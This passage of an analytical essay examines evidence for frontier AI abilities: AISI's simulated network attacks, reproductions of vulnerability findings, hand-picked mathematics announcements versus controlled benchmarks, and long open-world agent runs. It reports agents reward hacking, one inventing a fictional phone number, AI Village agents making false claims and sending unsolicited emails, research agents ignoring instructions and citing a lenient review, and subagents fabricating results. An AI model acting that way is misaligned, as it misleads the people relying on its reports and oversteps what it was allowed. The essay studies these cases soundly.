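where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from about 11% to 60%, and for 6 in 10, from about 31% to 83%.

The results on this network do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better. The two intervals overlap a good deal, and if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as six to three would occur about 37% of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

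Other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is an improvement. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions of Mythos Preview can clearly take over The Last Ones, whatever their exact success rates.

The two versions also confused comparisons with other models. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI identifies the newer checkpoint as the one that Anthropic's partners received in April. Some people who argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview were comparing it with a weaker version than the partners had.

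AISI's simulations have no active defenders, lack security tools that real networks often have, and impose no penalty for setting off alarms. The attacker also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks, but not that it could attack well-defended ones. At the success rate of 30% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

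Anthropic's search and AISI's simulation complement each other. Anthropic tested real programs, but it chose the targets, and outsiders can check only some of the findings. AISI, which is independent of the developer, gave several models the same task and counted every attempt, but its network was artificial. Neither tested whether a model could find an unknown flaw and use it to take over a defended organisation.

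### Attempts to reproduce the findings with other models

A success by Mythos Preview does not show that older or cheaper models would have failed. Several security companies tested other models on vulnerabilities that Anthropic had made public. AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, tested mostly small, inexpensive models (Fort, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*). Vidoc Security, which also sells AI security tools, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and its post, *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, concludes that companies need such tools. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, describes a third experiment, run by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning products.

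| Test | What the models received | 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw | 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant piece of code, with context | Found by all 8 models | Fully explained by 1 of 8 models |
| Vidoc Security | The relevant file, divided into parts by the model | Found by both models in 3 of 3 runs | Found by Opus 4.6 in 3 of 3 runs and by GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep | The relevant file and a general request to find vulnerabilities | Found by no model | Found by no model |

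Vidoc and Semgrep both tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with very different results. A likely reason is that Vidoc's scaffold had the model plan the review and then assigned each part of the file to a separate agent. According to the essay, the models mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to examine.

All three experiments gave the models the relevant code, which made the task easier than searching a whole program. Fort's OpenBSD prompt also told the models what kind of behaviour to consider. But Anthropic's scaffold also pointed each copy of Mythos Preview at a single file, so the Vidoc test is closer to Anthropic's conditions than it may seem. The main difference is that Anthropic also had to examine files without serious flaws and rule out false alarms.

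False alarms are a serious weakness of the smaller models. After a reader raised the problem, Fort gave six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. All six found the flaw every time, but only one consistently recognised that the repaired code was safe. Three reported a vulnerability in every run on both versions, so a maintainer could not have used their warnings to tell whether the code needed fixing. In a follow-up, AISLE's *System Over Model* reports finding the FreeBSD flaw with small models and without hand-picked code. According to the essay, AISLE does not claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw this way.

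Neither Fort nor Vidoc built the full FreeBSD attack that Mythos Preview had produced. When Fort asked the models how they would get around one technical obstacle, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, which Fort did not test. The experiments show that some cheaper models can recognise some of the same flaws when a good scaffold directs their attention, but not that these models can match Mythos Preview at finding flaws throughout a large program or exploiting them.

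Findings from AISI, which has no product to sell, also suggest that cheaper models are close behind but have not caught up. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on the simulated networks. AISI estimates that the model is 4 to 7 months behind the frontier.

### A better model or a bigger search

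Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds and exploits vulnerabilities. For exploitation, it combined the benchmark results into an index and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on discovery is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to use the model, so at least part of the increase may have come from more searching.

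Results differ between projects. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. The essay attributes 271 of Firefox's 423 security fixes in April to Mythos Preview. People had already checked curl with several AI tools, and it offers fewer ways to attack it than a browser does, so it may have had few flaws left to find. A clearer comparison would be to run Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same programs with the same budget and count the confirmed flaws each model found.

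## Hand-selected demonstrations

A hand-selected demonstration consists of one or a few successes that someone, usually the developer, has chosen to display. If Anthropic had published only the $50 run that found the OpenBSD flaw, and not the $20,000 cost of the whole search, that would have been a typical example. Mathematics is a good field for comparing demonstrations with controlled tests, because developers have recently published many demonstrations in it and mathematicians have begun to set models research problems under controlled conditions.

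### What a chosen success leaves out

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists five things that announcements of mathematical successes tend to leave out. Four come from a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao: the failed attempts, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the answer was already in the literature. The fifth is how other models would have done on the same problems.

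An announcement from August 2026 has several of these gaps. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems, obtained with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes this as the cost per problem, and points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without finding a solution. Ten solutions from twelve attempts would be astonishing, whereas ten from a thousand would be a 1% success rate, which is still valuable but supports a much weaker claim.

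OpenAI acknowledged that people prepared the ten manuscripts with the model's help, but readers also need to know what those people told the model before it found the solutions. A solution's originality can range from repeating a published proof to combining known techniques in a new way, which is how mathematicians often solve problems. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

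A formal proof removes some of these doubts. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, and the formal statement matches the original problem, readers can be sure the result is correct without trusting the developer. But the proof doesn't show how many times the model failed before finding it, who had the main idea, or whether someone had already published that idea.

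People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem. Tsoukalas and others ran a proof-searching agent on 353 formal statements based on problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that it unambiguously settled. Some of the nine statements covered just one part or variant of a problem, and another depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had in mind.

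### How a literature search became ten solutions

Erdős left behind more than a thousand conjectures, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects on the website erdosproblems.com. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) describes how Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site in October 2025 and noticed a problem that looked too easy to be open. He entered it into ChatGPT, which pointed to an existing solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

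OpenAI's first public claim was modest. On 11 October, Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the "Sparks" paper and now worked at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved a problem "by realizing that it had actually been solved 20 years ago". Marcus quotes the line in *Erdosgate*, taking it from an explanation Bubeck wrote later. Bubeck called the wording tongue-in-cheek, but readers could see from it that the model had found someone else's solution.

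About a week later, that information disappeared. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, quotes a post by Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science: "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". According to The Decoder, Weil also claimed progress on eleven others and called the problems "open for decades". Bubeck and other OpenAI researchers made similar claims.

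The claim changed meaning at this step, although the evidence stayed the same. To "find" a solution can mean to locate it or to work it out. "Open" was also ambiguous, because on Bloom's site it meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The words "previously unsolved" wrongly implied that nobody had solved the problems before. If that were true, GPT-5 could not have located the solutions, so readers concluded that it had worked them out.

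Bloom quickly called the posts "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explained what "open" meant. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The next day Bubeck deleted the original post and said people had misunderstood it. Weil's post also disappeared. Bubeck later wrote that the excitement had been about helping researchers find and connect existing knowledge, not about AI discovering new results on its own.

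GPT-5 found papers that the curator of the collection had missed, which is good evidence that it can search a scattered literature. OpenAI's staff presented the episode as evidence that it could do original mathematics. Olson corrects that inflated claim but understates what the model did by describing it as having scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them.

### New results from later models

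Within months, AI systems were doing some of what the deleted posts had claimed. According to a list started by Tao, AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" by February 2026. Howlett reports that most of this help was still literature search. Google's Gemini, for example, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled one problem without mentioning Erdős. In many other cases a model had combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two it had produced an original proof with little human input. None of these proofs would have attracted much attention if a human had written it.

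In May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was impressed by the result, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge published a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed, and credited the discovery to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

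Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI in October, now describes the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other Erdős problems as "a watershed moment". Language models had solved important open problems by the summer after his correction, so it would have been a mistake to take the correction as evidence that they could not.

### First Proof and its ten unpublished problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof, a challenge of ten problems from their own research. They had solved the problems but not published the proofs, so they knew that every problem had a solution and that a model was unlikely to have seen one. Contestants had one week, less time than people had needed to solve at least one of the problems.

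The precautions did not work perfectly. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medallist, had forgotten about a partial proof on a personal website, and someone found an archived copy. The organisers also received many purported proofs from people who could not judge whether they were correct. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that a model will produce a confident answer about 90% of the time, so experts had to check everything. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked at many of the circulating proofs and found most bogus, though a few seemed possibly right.

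The organisers of an open contest cannot easily know how many attempts came before a submission or how much the sender helped the model. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shared attempts from an internal model that the company had run on all ten problems, so readers at least knew how many problems the model had tried.

For a second round with new problems, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 resulting submissions, two or three to each, without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This figure counts a problem if any of the four systems did well on it, so a single system may have solved fewer than seven.

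The referees also assessed novelty, exposition and citations, which Lean cannot check, and they could request revisions to a flawed proof instead of rejecting it. But their judgements are partly subjective, and experts have to repeat this work for each new system.

### FrontierMath Erdős: two solutions or five

Adamczewski and Bloom took a different approach with FrontierMath Erdős, released in September 2026. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. It works without human help or internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program rechecks each proof from the beginning, so a model cannot pass by changing the statement or tampering with its own tools.

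In the official run, five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different configurations of the agent. Across all the attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures:

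| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Whether a network that is almost two-colourable in every finite part can need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
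| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast the number of connections can grow in a network that avoids a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

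Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems when given one attempt at each, for up to $300 per attempt. This gives an estimated success rate of about 3% on problems of this kind, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 1% to 10%. When researchers kept trying and spent more, the number of problems it had solved at least once rose to five. Both figures are correct, but only the first comes from a procedure that gave every model the same chance. Nobody knows how many problems the other four models would have solved with the same additional attempts.

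The official figure also depends on the researchers' $300 cost limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software counted its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Some attempts therefore cost over $500. Astra resolved three conjectures in the official run, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded problem 1 because solving it had cost $405. They acknowledge that this correction is imperfect, because Astra planned its work around a budget display that overstated how much money it had left.

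On their own, the official scores are weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If two equally good models differed on exactly two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same model solved both. Repeated attempts strengthen the evidence. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, always for less than $300, while every other model had made one attempt at each and failed.

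Reporting only selected successes can hide most of the cost. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost $1,586 altogether, so a developer could truthfully announce that its model had solved five important open problems with about $1,600 of computation. Adamczewski and Bloom spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, roughly 140 times as much. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten results may also count only successful attempts, since it covers the tokens needed to find those solutions.

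Failures on individual problems are much less informative. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and resolved none, but that is only about three attempts per conjecture. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three independent attempts about 30% of the time.

The benchmark may also understate the models' mathematical ability. A model might find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results not yet in Lean's library. Models also get no credit for partial progress. The benchmark does not, however, require them to come up with a question worth asking, which Adamczewski and Bloom note is often the harder part of research.

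### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which carries a $1 million prize and asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the effort used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computation, and that mathematicians questioned how to verify and credit such results. Willison quotes Tao, who warned the same month that researchers might now have an incentive to stop sharing promising ideas.

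Later in September, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it did not name them, so outsiders could not yet check the claim. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results.

OpenAI disclosed some details that demonstrations usually omit, including that it had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is not a success rate. Some families contain only progress on a problem, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. The true rate could be higher or lower, and it also depends on how OpenAI chose the problems.

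OpenAI said each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. It did not give the computing time for each problem, but if all 4,000 had used that much, the total would work out to about 32 hours for each published family. That is still little computing time for research, but about ten times the average OpenAI gave.

Human guidance is harder to assess. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single agent had produced nearly every paper from a single prompt, but it withheld the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. Some prominent results did not follow the standard procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From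 An Unreleased Model* names two, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, and adds that people edited the second write-up for readability.

OpenAI had consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the panel had urged companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing. OpenAI only partly followed this advice. Engadget says the panel confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the panel has not endorsed them.

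Mathematicians started to find mistakes almost immediately. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Outsiders have the best reason to trust those proofs, although someone still has to check what the formal statements mean and whether the results are new. The rest need expert referees, and refereeing could take months or years for claims as large as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in computer science.

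Even if many of the manuscripts turn out to be wrong, the release will probably contain far more new mathematics than any earlier demonstration. Outsiders cannot yet establish how often the model succeeds, how much the prompts helped, or whether a model available to them would do as well.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

In biology, no program can check a discovery the way Lean checks a proof. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) claims that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

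Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 candidate genes, selected about 3,500 systems and narrowed these to 20. One agent noticed a series of regularly repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for a possible reverse transcriptase in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the combination ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

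The scale of this search was public, so readers could see that the finding was selected from many candidates. But Anthropic described it as an early result from one of its first research programmes, and readers can't tell from that how many other searches found nothing.

The laboratory evidence supports only part of what people said about the finding. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scientists reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on an infected bacterium and found many small RNA molecules coming from the repeats. They then put the repeats into E. coli and found such molecules again. They have not shown that the supposed enzyme acts as an enzyme, or what the system does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless told the UN Security Council that the preliminary finding "may constitute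 a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota, who was not involved, called the results very interesting but said they don't demonstrate gene editing.

Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen claimed to have described the same viral sequences in unpublished doctoral research. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, in a report that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre had used Claude extensively during that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its work with the model.

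If Mestre's account is right, Claude was not the first to find the pattern, but it may still have found it independently, depending on whether Mestre's material reached the model. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic denies having trained the model on user transcripts, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's unpublished work. Anthropic has acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have recognised the repeats beside it and what they might mean.

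Releasing the full prompts and logs would show whether the agent found the repeats by examining the DNA or was looking for them from the start. The logs would not rule out that something in its training had led it to them. Anthropic could test for that by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre began sharing the work. Establishing what ART does would still require further experiments. The results have so far appeared only as a preprint, without peer review.

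### Finding abilities that no test covers

Despite these gaps, demonstrations often provide the first evidence of a new ability. OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May 2026, about four months before FrontierMath Erdős existed, and Bloom selected the benchmark's problems partly in the hope that their solutions would have a similar impact. OpenAI says it expanded its evaluations on open problems after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks.

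Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which introduces another collection of open problems, treats the best AI results as an "existence proof" and offers a fixed set of problems as a "denominator". Anyone who tries something new with a model can produce an existence proof. Building a fixed set of problems requires knowing which ability to test, choosing suitable problems and finding a way to grade the answers, all of which is easier after a first success.

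A controlled test can also miss an ability that a demonstration has already revealed. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős less than two months after Alpöge credited it with helping to find the Jacobian counterexample. It is unclear how much Alpöge guided the model or how many attempts it took. But any mathematician can check the counterexample by calculation, and someone who had seen only the benchmark score would not have expected Fable 5 to help find it.

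## Single long tasks studied in detail

An open-world evaluation, like a demonstration, may consist of a single success, but the evaluator discloses more about it. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to state which ability they are testing and what a success would imply, record when, why and how humans step in, analyse and publish the logs, and report the cost. They also recommend dry runs to find faults in the set-up, and live monitoring, for example by a second agent that flags anomalies.

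Almost every published open-world evaluation in the survey lacked at least one of four things: a clear definition of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, and reporting of cost and capability together. Many of these evaluations are therefore still close to demonstrations.

An open-world evaluation is a long, realistic task that people judge mainly by reading the logs. The task has many interdependent steps and would normally take a person days or weeks. In 2025, Anthropic livestreamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game Pokémon Red, where it stayed stuck in one place for about 80 hours. Like the C compiler project, this ran in a closed environment but still counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include agents' real work, such as Anthropic's search of Firefox for security flaws, which aimed mainly to fix them, only if the developer systematically and publicly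 documents what the agent did.

### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Their own first evaluation tested whether an agent could get an app through Apple's submission process, which involves security certificates, a privacy policy, several forms and a review that often takes days. They asked for a simple app because they were not testing programming ability. The agent would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. They also counted how often humans helped, and recorded whether the agent could have managed without that help.

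The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that can work for days and control a web browser. It had a virtual Mac with broad permissions and accounts with Apple, Gmail and GitHub (which hosts code and web pages). The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model usage. The researchers then did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed several problems the runs revealed.

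In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Building and submitting it cost about $25, while checking on the review cost roughly $975.

The cost of waiting is a poor measure of a task's difficulty. OpenClaw normally checks for updates every 30 minutes, but the researchers had it check every five. Partway through, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents (helper agents with a narrower job) and switched to shorter memory files. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400.

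Humans stepped in five times. Four of these had nothing to do with the agent's ability: a restart after OpenClaw crashed, a required approval before release, and security dialogs in which Apple blocks simulated clicks. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details that the researchers had given it earlier. After a team member suggested reusing them, the agent found a stored key that made logging in unnecessary. The researchers consider this a failure to keep track of information over a long task, since the agent could clearly handle the login process. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call.

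### Findings that a pass or fail would have missed

A pass-or-fail result for this run leaves out the most useful findings. The run passed by its main criterion, but an automated benchmark that allowed no human help would probably have recorded a failure, because the agent could not get past Apple's security dialogs alone.

When filling in Apple's form, the agent entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction. It could have asked for a real one, as it had asked about the login details. Nobody noticed until the researchers read the logs. They think the evaluation itself may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had told it that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. A user who tells an agent not to bother them could encourage the same behaviour.

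The invented phone number also affects how successful the run sounds. The paper reports one avoidable intervention, but in the essay version Kapoor and colleagues count two errors, because the invented number was an error that needed no intervention. A reader who hears only about the intervention might assume everything else went well.

Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. Publication is therefore weak evidence of an app's quality. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the study could not test how the agent would respond to a rejection.

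A single success was enough to justify a warning, because a spammer would have to set up the environment only once and could then submit many apps, each for about $25 plus the cost of waiting. The researchers told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it.

Benchmarks can also test for unsafe shortcuts and measure how common they are. In November 2026, the OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday office tasks with realistic files such as emails, receipts and spreadsheets. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents with leading models failed to fully complete four in ten tasks. *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 26,151 of the 53,100 runs met the requirements for correctness, but about one in ten of these (2,589) had a safety failure.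 Studying a single app cannot produce such a rate. However, nobody had set out to look for a fictional phone number, and an automatic check finds only the problems it was designed to find.

### A compiler, a browser, a shop and a village

Kapoor and colleagues describe ten other open-world evaluations from February 2025 to March 2026, including four that differ widely in purpose and supervision. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a processor can run. Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes programming tools, had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, managing stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. In AI Village, the organisation AI Digest gives several agents their own computers and a group chat,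 and sets them goals such as raising money for charity.

| Project | Length and cost | Human role | Success | Shortcomings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks, about $20,000 | Monitoring | Compiled the Linux kernel and passed 99% of a demanding test suite | Less efficient than the standard compiler GCC with its optimisations turned off; at around 100,000 lines of code, bug fixes started to break existing features |
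| Cursor's browser | One week, an estimated $10,000 to $50,000 | Set-up only | Displayed simple websites with an engine written from scratch | Far from ready for general use; only two or three agents worked effectively until the project adopted a hierarchy |
| Project Vend | Several weeks, cost not disclosed | Monitoring | Made a weekly profit in its second phase | Lost money in its first phase; later, Wall Street Journal staff manipulated the agent into giving away stock |
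| AI Village | Many months, about $50,000 a year | Set-up only | Built word games and launched a newsletter | False claims, unproductive loops and trouble using graphical interfaces |

The ten projects cost from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship between cost and difficulty. The accounts often come only from the people who ran the projects.

The amount of human help can decide the outcome. In another of the ten projects, researchers asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents resorted to reward hacking. With human guidance, Claude Code produced a network that could do calculations it hadn't been trained on. Reporting only the guided attempt would have given a very different picture of what the agents could do.

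AI Village shows why the researchers recommend live monitoring. Its agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and reading the logs afterward is too late to stop emails from reaching people.

Enthusiasts saw Carlini's compiler as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics found it disappointing compared with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. One user reported that it failed to compile "Hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes.

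Both groups could be right, because they were judging different abilities and nobody had clearly settled which one the project was testing. A compiler that handles Linux is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task. But its inefficient output and the trouble with bug fixes suggest that these agents could not produce software that other people could rely on and maintain. It was also unclear which ability Cursor's browser project was testing. If the evaluators had stated the ability in advance, readers would have known which of these conclusions they were claiming.

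### Research questions from unpublished papers

Anyone can test a compiler by giving it programs to compile, but many research questions have no such test because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. Most evaluations of agents on AI research avoid this difficulty by giving the agents a fixed measure to improve, such as how quickly a small model trains.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues propose a method called shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They give an agent ample resources and the central question of a high-quality paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as if it were a conference submission. The agent can neither have memorised the paper's findings nor look them up, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

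The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One, from a team that includes AISI researchers, is about whether a language model's personality traits can be treated as directions in the space of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. If so, developers could measure a trait and adjust it by changing the weights along that direction. The other, from a University of Toronto team, is about models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from earlier data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

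Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 for model usage, separate credit for renting processors, access to the open web, and six days, including a one-day extension. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and they helped set the budgets. During the runs, the researchers fixed a bug in OpenClaw, granted the extension, and asked the agents to make their papers more readable. The authors then gave these scores:

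| Criterion | Personality traits | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The written reviews explain the low scores. David Africa of AISI thought the agent had picked its five personality traits by hand, without a principled reason. The agent also trained the model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which could make its control over the trait look better than it was. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent had concluded that no warning signal could work after trying a few without success. That agent's fallback method closely resembled earlier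 work. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The agents did better on the engineering. Without human help, they reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and used hundreds of hours of processor time on experiments. Both reviewers said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. One agent found that training a model to adopt only the style of a badly behaved model did not make it behave badly more generally. Africa considered this result significant because it was unexpected.

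### Why the agents' papers fell short

Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs and identified five recurring failures. The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. They tested ambitious ideas on small, handpicked or artificial datasets, rejected them when the results were weak, and presented the negative results as substantial findings.

The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism, mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Each agent could send drafts to a subagent acting as a referee and to outside AI reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the human reviews. When one outside tool was more lenient than the rest, both agents cited its approval in their final reports.

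Neither agent backtracked effectively. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, with more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible instead of starting afresh. The other agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The researchers acknowledge that they had required a paper and given the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

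The agents also managed their resources badly. They could check their spending and the remaining time at any point, but both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also increasingly ignored instructions as the runs went on. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, for which the conference would have rejected them without review.

Readers could have found the weak experiments and the extra page from the papers alone, but they would have needed the logs to learn that the agents had the money and time to do better, and had received useful criticism and failed to act on it. The logs also provide evidence against some other explanations. The researchers found no significant reward hacking. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case before the final draft.

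### Blind peer review as a test of AI research

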